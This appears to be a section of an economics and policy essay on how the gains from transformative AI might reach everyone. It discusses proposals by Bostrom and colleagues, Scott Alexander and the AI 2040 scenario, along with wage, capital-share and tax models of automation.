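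One is universal benefit, which applies the argument about the girl in Azerbaijan to everyone alive at the transition and anyone else it could harm. Bostrom and colleagues thought this might generalise to a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially where nobody could pay after the harm. Extinction is an extreme case because it would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so any compensation has to come in the outcomes where things go well. Bostrom and colleagues added that governments should apply the principle carefully, because it could otherwise discourage useful experiments and inventions.

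The other requirement is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If a tiny fraction of all resources could satisfy a wide range of people's values, someone should make sure it does. The requirement covers only values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely ("resource-satiable" values) and that nobody strongly opposes except because of the resources they would use. A basic income for everyone would probably qualify.

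Bostrom and colleagues illustrated the idea with a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. Once the country is rich enough, even this slight concern leads the planner to discourage factory farming, but a planner with no concern for animals never will. As with foreign aid from an extremely rich state, what matters most is that there is some concern.

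They also gave an example in which 5 per cent of world output could pay for an income of $40,000 for every person, along with excellent health care and entertainment. The case for paying it would then be much stronger than the case for a basic income today. Output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings, and an equal share of it would be about $800,000. For someone starting on the 2017 average of about $11,000, the $40,000 would provide nearly three quarters of the gain in well-being from an equal share if well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, but only 30 per cent if it is logarithmic. The free services would raise both figures, but on the logarithmic curve the other 95 per cent of output would still matter a great deal.

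Universal benefit is owed to people because they bore the risk of the transition, while epsilon-magnanimity is justified by how little generosity would cost. Epsilon-magnanimity therefore requires very little until the total is enormous, but it can help people who bore none of the risk, such as those born afterwards.

Neither requirement settles how large anyone's share should be. Bostrom and colleagues wrote of a "commensurate" portion, "some share" and a "reasonable degree" of compensation, but gave no formula for any of them. Equal risk may not call for equal payments, since a child who dies in a catastrophe loses more years than a ninety-year-old does. Payments could also depend on how much the developers gain, which would turn universal benefit into a rule about proportions.

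They offered directions but no amounts for the rest of the wealth, including how far to limit its concentration, so an owner who gave away either 0.1 per cent or half could claim to meet their requirements. Like Greene, they saw a reason to act before anyone knows who will build superintelligence, and suggested something like insurance, with the winners sharing part of the gains. They thought this applied to power too, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives.

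### The moon argument

Scott Alexander made an extreme version of the argument from abundance in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026. He was replying to a fear then common in Silicon Valley that people had only a few years left to get rich before AI made their labour worthless and trapped them in a permanent underclass. Alexander thought most futures with very advanced AI would end in either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline" of possibilities in between where a few oligarchs own everything.

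Alexander thought the losers would be fine even there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so in Alexander's worst case a person would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander suggested spending the last years before superintelligence helping the transition go well, because someone who spent them chasing money might get a moon 20 per cent bigger than everyone else's.

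Many readers objected, and Alexander restated the argument more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. He meant the argument for anxious, well-off people, not the poor, who have good reason to want more money now. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People with no savings would stay as well off as they are today if 1 per cent of all wealth reached them through charity or government. After millionfold growth, they would need only 0.0001 per cent. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government, so Alexander expected societies to redistribute enough.

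Alexander also conceded that people in the industries AI reaches first might have a very bad time before the growth arrives, that there could be very many of them, and that their hardship could outlast their savings. Alexander took coups and rule by a tiny elite seriously too, but saw them as threats to democracy and freedom more than to living standards.

The 1 per cent target is low for a test of inclusion. A person whose income stays the same while the economy grows a hundredfold avoids poverty but receives none of the gain. Raising everyone to ten times today's average income would take 10 per cent, the same proportion Amodei pledged, but of everyone's wealth rather than one person's. That would bring 91 per cent of the possible gain if well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, and half of it if well-being is logarithmic.

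Most of what the American government redistributes also stays in the United States. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a harsher case, in which only the United States captures the wealth from AI and its government gives nothing to foreigners. If American billionaires then gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold (16 doublings) before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. After hundredfold growth, the same 1 per cent would provide a single payment of about $760 per person. Giving 1 per cent might therefore be enough to include the whole world after growth large enough to colonise the solar system, but it would do little after growth on the scale of the industrial revolution.

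Whether a moon is a generous share also depends on what its owner wants to do with it. A moon is far more than anyone needs for a house, a garden and a good hospital. But the stars of a galaxy like the Milky Way contain more than a billion billion times as much matter as our Moon, and an owner who could turn matter into extra years of life might value that difference greatly.

### Years of life, computation and new minds

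Extra comforts quickly become less valuable because people have limited time to enjoy them. Nobody can sleep in two houses at once or eat thirty dinners in an evening. Resources used to give people more time, or to support more people, do not run into this limit.

Bostrom and colleagues thought that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that protects people from ageing and most accidents, perhaps by running their minds on computers. How long people lived might then depend on how much usable energy they had. If a mind needed the same amount of energy each year and could store the rest, a thousand times as much energy would keep it running a thousand times as long.

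Storing energy is a real difficulty, because the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁴ times as much power as a human body uses. A person who owned one star would have more energy than they needed until it burned out. A thousand similar stars would burn out at about the same time, so owning them would lengthen the person's life only if they could take out the fuel and use it slowly. There may be a way around this, since a mind on a computer could run faster. At double speed, it would have two years of experience in one calendar year and use at least twice the energy. A richer person could therefore have more experience before their stars burned out, up to whatever speed physics allows.

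It is also uncertain whether a life a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good. If each year counted for 1 per cent less than the year before, an endless life would be worth only a hundred times its first year, and a thousand years would provide more than 99.99 per cent of that. On this view, long life is like comfort, and a modest share of resources is enough to provide nearly all of its value. But people discount years by their distance from the present, so someone at the end of a thousand-year life might want the next year as much as any earlier one.

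For people who care about how many good lives there are, additional resources might stay just as valuable however many there already are. Bostrom and colleagues cited estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, enough for about 10³⁵ human lives or at least 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will value half of those stars half as much as all of them.

The same person can have both kinds of values. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicted that their own selfish desires would "get saturated almost immediately", leaving the rest of the universe's resources for the welfare of other minds. If 1 per cent of all resources could satisfy everyone's personal wants, people who want to fill the universe with happy lives could give up that 1 per cent and still achieve 99 per cent of their aim. Epsilon-magnanimity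 relies on bargains like this, in which people give up very little. Such bargains would not help two groups who both wanted the whole universe for different purposes, because however many galaxies there were, any that one group gained would be lost to the other.

If digital minds are cheap to create, they could also make a guaranteed minimum unaffordable. Rich countries support children whose parents cannot, and Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that this support would quickly collapse if parents could create as many digital children as they liked. After hundredfold growth, seven doublings of the population would bring average income below where it started. If digital people copied themselves once a day, that would take a week. A promise to include everyone therefore needs a rule about who can create new minds. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that anyone who wants to do so could first have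 to set aside enough money to give the new mind a decent life.

### Two galaxies each

The dispute over such goods became concrete in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) set out a scenario for the transition to superintelligence. The scenario is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

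Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which material comfort is eventually no longer a problem. AI takes over most white-collar jobs, and voters respond with a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, believed AI could create a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

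An epilogue and a supplement on space governance then cover the rest of the universe. Kokotajlo and colleagues left this out of the main text because, according to Alexander, they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies too strange.

In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim to resources in space. A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* put the expected size of each claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which contains about as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways. Each person would therefore get about two Milky Ways' worth. People may sell their claims, including in exchange for assets on Earth, and those who were rich before superintelligence can buy them. Rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere.

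The supplement suggests several ways to soften the result. People might have to wait before they could sell, although Kokotajlo and colleagues thought even this somewhat paternalistic. Governments might hand out a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. A tenth might go to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also covers how to enforce ownership across such distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops its suggestion of putting an AI on every spacecraft to stop the settlers from breaking the rules. Without a safeguard like this, a settler could break a contract and the news might take millions of years to reach everyone the settler trades with.

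This gives inclusion almost complete priority over how the gains are divided. Everyone gets a valuable claim at the start, and who ends up with what then depends on trade. Some people could remain far poorer than others forever, but everyone would be rich by the standards of 2026.

Critics replied that the gap would be in years of life, so comparing it to a gap in luxuries was misleading. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If lifespan is proportional to energy, the owner of one galaxy will live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how much money each had in the decade when AI overtook people. The critics added that the developed world is already far richer than any society of 500 years ago, and people there still die because they cannot afford medicine or a home.

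They also objected that people who expect wealth to fix everyone's place forever have a strong reason to get as much as they can before superintelligence arrives, and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. Kokotajlo and colleagues had themselves raised a version of this problem in the supplement, warning that if people expected bargaining power to determine the division, they would spend the crucial period competing for position instead of working together to reduce the risks.

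The critics proposed banning the sale of claims, or dividing only the space within a thousand light years of Earth at first and deciding on each further shell later. The second shell alone would have seven times the volume of the first, so the division of almost all space would still be undecided. But they also said they would consider humanity lucky to get the future in *AI 2040*, even with its inequality.

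It is unclear whether many people would sell. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the participant who estimated the size of the claims also doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The world's present wealth divided by 20 billion galaxies is about $25,000 per galaxy. Buyers would be much richer by 2040, but so would sellers, and someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would have little need to sell. Still, the people who did sell might be the most impatient or the worst informed, and they would be deciding for future selves who might live a million years later.

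Some people in the same discussion objected to the broad claims themselves, worrying that large parts of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, who might waste them or use them badly. Epsilon-magnanimity doesn't address this worry, because it covers only values that others resist because of the resources they require. Other participants replied that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than fighting over religion. One of the scenario's creators wrote that in practice, people should mostly hand such questions to AIs that are good enough at philosophy, but conceded that building them might be very difficult.

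Both sides also assume that property rights will survive superintelligence, an assumption that *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules. Alexander had suggested earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that well-meaning superintelligences might level out human inequalities.

If property does survive, the dispute depends mainly on whether extra years ever lose their value. On the estimate that the reachable universe could support 10³⁵ human lives, a ten-billionth of it could support about 10²⁵. If the owner of that share could spend all of it on extending one life, and each year were worth a trillionth less than the one before, they would get practically all the value any life could have. A thousand times more resources would then add almost nothing. The critics' argument requires years to keep their full value more or less forever. Nobody has lived past 122,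 so there is little evidence either way.

This should not much reassure a defender of the epilogue. If years do keep their value, the owner of a thousand galaxies gains 999 times the value of the other person's entire life. Even a small chance that the critics are right could then outweigh the benefit of letting people sell. On the priority view, the difference would be even harder to justify, because the extra years would all go to the person who already had more.

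The critics' premise also makes exclusion much worse. If people who reach the 2040s can live for millions of years, someone who dies of a treatable disease in 2035 loses millions of years rather than a few decades. Getting medicine and a secure income to everyone would then be more urgent than if AI only made people comfortable. Even those who think it matters enormously how the galaxies are divided would have reason to include everyone first, as long as doing so did not also settle the division.

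Dividing the resources in stages might allow this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Future people could correct a bad first division once they had a better idea of how long lives can be and what they are worth. But the owners of the first tenth might have a century to build up their power before anyone divided the second, and they would need a reason not to take the rest.

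## How gains from automation reach people without redistribution

In *AI 2040*, governments give everyone a citizen's dividend and a claim to part of space. Without such help, people have to rely on wages, income from capital and cheaper goods. Markets alone have never provided for everyone, since young children and people too ill to work live on what relatives or governments give them. Transformative AI would make far more people dependent on relatives or governments if employers stopped paying enough for their work. Economists disagree about whether that would happen.

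### Higher wages, smaller share

Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*aK*ˢ + (1 − *a*)*L*ˢ]¹ᐟˢ

*Y* is output, *K* is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and *L* is the amount of labour. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much production relies on capital, and 1 − *a* reflects how much it relies on labour. The exponent *s* equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2 per cent more machines per worker.

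Firms that compete for workers will pay each one what an extra worker would add to output. The labour share is then

(1 − *a*)*L*ˢ ÷ [*aK*ˢ + (1 − *a*)*L*ˢ]

and the wage is the labour share times *Y*/*L*.

Suppose both weights are one half and there is one unit each of labour and capital. Output is then 1, the wage is 0.50 and the labour share is 50 per cent, whatever the elasticity. Investors then build machines until there are 10 units of capital. With an elasticity of 2, *s* is one half, so the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × √10 + 0.5, or about 2.08. Output is the square of that, 4.33. Labour's share falls to 0.5 ÷ 2.08, or 24 per cent, but the wage rises to 1.04.

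| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the investment | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% | 3.29 |
| Infinite (perfect substitution) | 5.50 | 0.50 | 9% | 5.00 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, machines are of little use without people to work with them, so firms bid up wages and capital owners end up with less than they started with. If it is 2, workers earn twice as much as before, but their share of output falls by half. That result could please someone who cares about inclusion but alarm someone who cares about how the gains are divided. Workers gain nothing only if machines are perfect substitutes for them, in which case output rises more than fivefold and owners receive all of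 the increase.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes a prediction by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that nearly all income will go to capital. The essay reports that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below 1, but those estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. It finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier and raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent. It objects to assuming that the share will reach 100 per cent, an outcome that normally requires investors to keep adding capital forever.

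Whether investors would keep building machines depends partly on how fast machines wear out or become obsolete. With an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of capital in the example earns 0.50 a year at first, 0.33 once there are 10 units, and never less than 0.25. If machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year and investors want another 5 per cent for waiting, an extra machine always earns more than the 15 per cent they need. They keep building, and the labour share shrinks towards zero. If computer chips lose 30 per cent a year because better ones keep arriving, investors need 35 per cent and stop at 6.25 units, where the labour share settles at 29 per cent. Fast progress in AI helps to cause the fall in the labour share, but it could also slow that fall by making chips obsolete sooner.

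In these cases, investors add more machines of the same kind. AI also changes what machines can do, which amounts to raising capital's weight, *a*. With 10 units of capital and an elasticity of 2, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 doubles output, from 4.33 to 8.68, but cuts the wage from 1.04 to 0.29. Workers can gain from more machines but lose from more capable ones, and much of the disagreement between economists is about which effect would be stronger.

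### Machines that do the same work as people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) studied machines that can do exactly what workers do. Their production function is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *H* is human labour, *M* machine labour and *K* traditional capital such as buildings. An extra machine worker earns its owner the going wage. It also makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, which lowers wages and raises the return on capital by the same total amount.

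For example, let output be the square root of *K* × (*H* + *M*), and start with one unit of capital, one human worker and no machine workers. Output is 1 and the wage is 0.50. Adding one machine worker raises output to 1.41 and lowers the wage to 0.35. The higher return on capital then encourages people to build more of it. Once there are two units of capital, the wage is back at 0.50, but the human worker now gets a quarter of output instead of half.

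Korinek and Stiglitz thought this outcome "would not be too bad" for workers who care only about their absolute income. In the simplest case, wages hold steady while workers' share of total income goes to zero. But wages may take a long time to recover. Korinek and Stiglitz cited research suggesting that the capital stock might take decades to adjust.

Workers do worse if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If *K* in the example is land, fixed at one unit, the wage stays at 0.35 after the first machine worker arrives and drops to 0.05 with 99 machine workers for each human. Output is then ten times as large as before, and landowners receive half of it. Workers can lose even if land matters only for housing, because rich owners can outbid them for homes near city centres and leave them with long commutes.

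In these examples the winners gain more than the workers lose, so they could compensate the workers and still come out ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz argued that government compensation would make the economy more efficient as well as fairer, because it would replace insurance that people cannot buy. If people could buy this insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, many would insure themselves against inventions that lower their wages, and the winners would have to pay out. Insurers do not sell it, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology that nobody has thought of yet. By the time people can describe the risk, it may be large enough to make the premium unaffordable.

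If transferring money to workers wastes enough of it, there may be no way to leave them as well off as they were, and they would have good reason to oppose the technology. Where markets work badly, an invention can hurt everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that this happened in the Great Depression. In their account, better farming methods made food so cheap that farmers could not afford to move to the cities or buy what city workers made, so both groups became poorer. Many historians put more weight on banking and monetary policy, but the argument explains how people can fail to reach new jobs even when those jobs exist.

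### When average wages have to rise

Fears that technology will impoverish workers in general rest largely on verbal arguments, Caselli and Manning (2017) wrote in *Robot Arithmetic*, and formal models tend to contradict them. Their simplest model has one kind of worker and one kind of good. Total wages are what remains of output after firms have paid for everything else:

*wL* = *Y* − *X* − (*r* + δ)*K*

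Here *w* is the wage, *X* is the cost of materials, *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose a better technology raises output from the same inputs. If the interest rate does not change, the owners of existing capital earn no more than before. If firms add capital, the last unit earns only enough to cover its cost. The gain must therefore go to workers.

Caselli and Manning found that when there are many kinds of workers and goods, some workers can lose, but at least one kind must gain. The average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. If people can also move freely between occupations, every kind of worker gains. A driver who loses work to a self-driving car benefits from higher pay for nurses only by becoming a nurse or having a nurse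 share the money. Free movement between occupations is more realistic for a school leaver than for a 55-year-old driver.

These results also require competitive markets and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If robots needed a scarce mineral, the second condition would fail and the mineral's owners could take the gains. Firms with more power over prices could also take them. The 2019 published version is slightly more cautious than the original and describes a fall in all workers' wages as "unlikely".

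The argument is least helpful for the case that matters most here, in which machines can replace people entirely. Caselli and Manning assumed that human labour stays scarce. When they considered robots identical to people, they concluded that wages and all prices would eventually fall to zero, in an economy of "total abundance". They added that such an economy could not arrive instantly and that their model did not cover the transition. If wages reached zero ten years before food prices did, people with no other income would starve in the meantime.

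The other weak point is the assumption that the interest rate stays constant. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) argued that automation raises the return on wealth, which lets owners keep part of the gain that Caselli and Manning assigned to workers. Wages can then stagnate, and so can the incomes of poorer people, who have little except their wages. Wealth left untouched for 30 years grows about 3.2-fold at 4 per cent a year and 5.7-fold at 6 per cent, but someone with no savings gets nothing from either rate.

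Interest rates on safe assets fell for decades while firms were automating, but Moll and colleagues separated safe assets from productive ones and found that returns on the productive ones, which matter for their argument, had risen. They concluded that automation could explain part of the rise in income and wealth inequality. Their findings concern automation that leaves much of the work to people. If machines did most of the work, the return on capital would matter more because capital would earn a larger share of income.

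### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled an economy moving towards AGI, defined as AI that can do every task people can. They divided work into very small tasks and ranked them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computation first. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the model, explaining that automation tends to pull wages down, while building more capital to complement the remaining human tasks pushes wages up.

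One of their examples shows how suddenly automation can go from raising wages to lowering them. There are 10 units of capital for each unit of labour, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so production depends heavily on people for whatever machines cannot do. When machines do half of the tasks, the wage is about 2.4 times its level before automation. It peaks at nearly seven times that level when machines do about 83 per cent of tasks, then falls back to where it started by the time they do 91 per cent. At that point so few tasks require a human that workers have to take jobs machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

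If there were 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, workers would not reach that point until machines did 99 per cent of tasks. This is why investment can protect wages. Korinek and Suh simulated four ways the race might go:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by roughly 2 per cent a year, like output |
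| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but others remain out of reach | Collapse, then begin to recover after about 9 years |

Faster automation can raise wage growth, up to a point. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that, as long as some tasks remain that machines cannot do, wages grow fastest in the long run, at 18 per cent a year, if machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks annually. If machines take over more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks annually, investment cannot keep up and wages eventually collapse.

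In both of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the wage ends up about 64 per cent lower than at the start and stays there, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. Despite the apparent contradiction, their model agrees with Caselli and Manning's until the last tasks disappear, provided that investors add capital fast enough to keep the return on it constant. In the AGI scenarios, that return instead roughly triples, because there is always more that machines can profitably do.

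The definition of transformative AI covers most valuable work, not all of it, so it leaves open what happens to wages. If the remaining work is essential and machines never learn to do it, the people who can do it might become very well paid. Korinek and Suh suggested that society might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest or judge, and that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But their main model treats all workers as interchangeable. When they allowed for different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earned ever more while automation sharply devalued most people's labour.

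Two further changes to the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI speeds up invention, it can make both workers and capital more productive. After full automation, the wage in this model equals a general measure of productivity, which would have to rise 2.8-fold to return the wage to its starting level. That might not take long if machines were doing most research. But if 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Labour loses its advantage over capital about 15 years later.

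The household in the model earns wages and also owns all the capital. It gets richer in every scenario because its capital income more than makes up for its lost wages. A real household with no savings would have only the falling wage.

### What a worker would cost to replace

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached the more hopeful-sounding conclusion that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Restrepo, who is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumed that AI becomes able to do all work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Computing power used for one job still can't be used for another. A person is therefore still worth hiring at any wage up to the cost of the computing power that would do the same work.

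Restrepo distinguished bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people. Even then, performers could not charge more than a machine performance would cost. Their wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

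Restrepo's figures suggest how small a share of total computing power human brains could come to supply. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 2023 estimate put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. In the long run, total computing power might reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Ten billion people, at the upper estimate for a brain, would supply 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

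The claim that total wages do not fall rests on a thought experiment. Suppose some workers left to set up a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before. Their output would be worth at least their old wages. In a competitive economy, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must already add at least that much to output in their current jobs. Since firms pay workers what they add, their total wages cannot be lower than before.

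Restrepo's model starts from an economy with no computing power, where people produce everything by their own labour. Korinek and Suh's workers also end up with the wage they would have earned if machines had never done any tasks. They lose the extra pay they had gained from working alongside machines. The two models are therefore more similar than they seem, and neither implies that a worker in 2026 would keep their present wage. To do as well in the separate zone as they do today, workers would need to bring tractors, factories and offices with them, most of which belong to other people.

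They would also need land. Restrepo acknowledged that the argument fails if AGI and the zone compete for other scarce resources, but thought the possible harm was limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Many people's wages can also fall even if total wages do not. If computing power is the main limit on automation, Restrepo expected total wages to rise smoothly and workers to move gradually out of the tasks machines take over. If the main limit is instead the quality of the algorithms, a single advance could suddenly cut an occupation's pay, while people whose work machines cannot yet do earn large temporary premiums.

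### Cheaper goods

Someone whose wage stays the same can still become richer if prices fall. In "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations and prices fell, so most of the remaining value went to consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, its developers could become extremely rich while keeping only a small part of the value it creates.

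For an early estimate in 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. With about 82 million users, that came to $97 billion for 2024. The main providers' American revenue from these products was about $7 billion, so on this measure users received more than nine tenths of the value. Such survey answers are rough, because the choice is hypothetical and people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Investors were also covering much of the cost of the services at the time, and they will eventually want to recover that money.

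Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century in which many firms could usually learn to make the same product. A few companies that controlled the best models or the chips might keep a much larger share of the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz noted that longer patents delay the fall in prices, and that lower prices mostly help people who already have money to spend.

AI will not make everything cheaper. Besides land and energy, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists minerals, care and human attention among the things that may stay scarce. Ruan also warned that prices could become a poor guide to value, since a digital service that does people immense good might cost almost nothing, while a monopolist could charge a high price for something harmful.

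Some prices may rise because AI needs the same resources as people do. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) described a study of Virginia, which has many data centres. The study forecast that future demand for electricity could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill, even though it found that data centres were paying the full cost of their own supply. In west London, data centres helped use up the local grid's capacity, and some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Marciniak noted that population growth and electric heating and transport also contributed.

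Suppose a family spends its whole income of $4,000 a month, including $1,600 on rent. Its income then falls to $2,000, while everything except housing becomes 90 per cent cheaper. Its old way of life now costs $1,840, so it is slightly better off than before. If the rent also rises by half, the same life costs $2,640, which the family cannot afford. Lower prices can therefore let people with low incomes share in the gains from automation, but only if the goods they most need do not stay expensive.

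### Young workers in 2026

Evidence from the labour market in 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers ("No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", August 2026). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total headcount ("Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure ("StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", Head Topics, November 2026).

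The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI was making it harder for young people to find work. One candidate is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In the American comparison, the 19 per cent gap between exposed and unexposed jobs could mean that AI destroyed work, moved young people into other occupations, or both. Even a precise estimate of the gap would miss any effect AI had on both groups, such as customers spending the money they saved on services that employ young people.

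The French pattern of less hiring but no fall in headcount is what we would expect if firms first stopped replacing staff who left, and only later dismissed people. It could also mean that the effect is small. Earlier research by Humlum and Vestergaard, summarised by Ruan, found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours barely changed in the first years.

None of this evidence can show what full automation would do. A young programmer who cannot find a job in 2026 can still train as an electrician, and the models' predictions differ most about what happens when no such alternative is left. Rising wages under partial automation would not settle the question either. In Korinek and Suh's example, when machines do half of the tasks, wages are more than twice as high as before automation and still rising.

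## Paying for a universal minimum

If machines take over most work, governments will have more people to support and less revenue from taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, showed that the maximum revenue from labour taxes, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. The money for a universal minimum would then have to come from taxes on capital, land or spending, or from publicly owned shares.

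In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, 5 per cent of world output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000, but only after output had grown at least fiftyfold. Many people could lose their wages long before then. In the United States, paying every adult $12,000 a year would have taken about 11 per cent of output in 2024.

### When taxes on AI would be enough

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, worked out when the income from AI could cover that $12,000. The model divides work into tasks that machines can do and tasks that only people can do. It keeps the division fixed, so nobody finds work in a newly invented job. The government can afford the payment when

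*B*/*Y* = Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R*

*B*/*Y* is the cost of the payment as a share of output. *R* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of automated capital, *c* is the part of that income they spend on running costs, and Θ is the part of the rest that the public receives through taxes, royalties or shares.

Nayebi then linked *R* to γ, which measures how productive AI makes the automated tasks. The inputs for the United States were that machines can do 42 per cent of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.66, people invest 22 per cent of output, and capital loses 5.6 per cent of its value a year. With these inputs, *R* is roughly 0.14 × γ¹·⁵.

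Nayebi set the public's share at 14.5 per cent, based on the rate of federal corporate tax American companies actually pay, and running costs at 60 per cent, based on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins. The resulting threshold for γ was 5.6, which Nayebi read as AI making automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as today. If the public's share were a third, the threshold would fall to 3.2. A payment costing 5 per cent of output, or about $5,500 per adult, would lower the two thresholds to 3.3 and 1.9.

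The figure of 5.6 cannot be right, because it requires capital to receive 190 per cent of national income. Even if capital owners received all national income, only 40 per cent of it would remain after running costs, and 14.5 per cent of that is 5.8 per cent of output. Nayebi's comparison of countries has the same problem. It uses headline tax rates for most of them, and only two of the rates are high enough to ever fund the benchmark.

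| Public's part of AI income | Nayebi's threshold | Most the public could receive, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 | 3.6% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 5.8% |
| 17% (Singapore) | 5.0 | 6.8% |
| 20.6% (Sweden) | 4.4 | 8.2% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 | 8.8% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 | 11.9% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 13.2% |

The meaning of γ is also doubtful. In Nayebi's production function, raising γ without adding machines or workers increases capital's share but lowers total output, whereas better AI should raise output. The budget equation does not depend on γ, though, and is more useful without it. If the public received a third, it could pay for the benchmark once capital's share reached 83 per cent, or only 33 per cent if running costs were zero. The required share is probably between the two, since running costs are partly other people's income, which governments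 can also tax.

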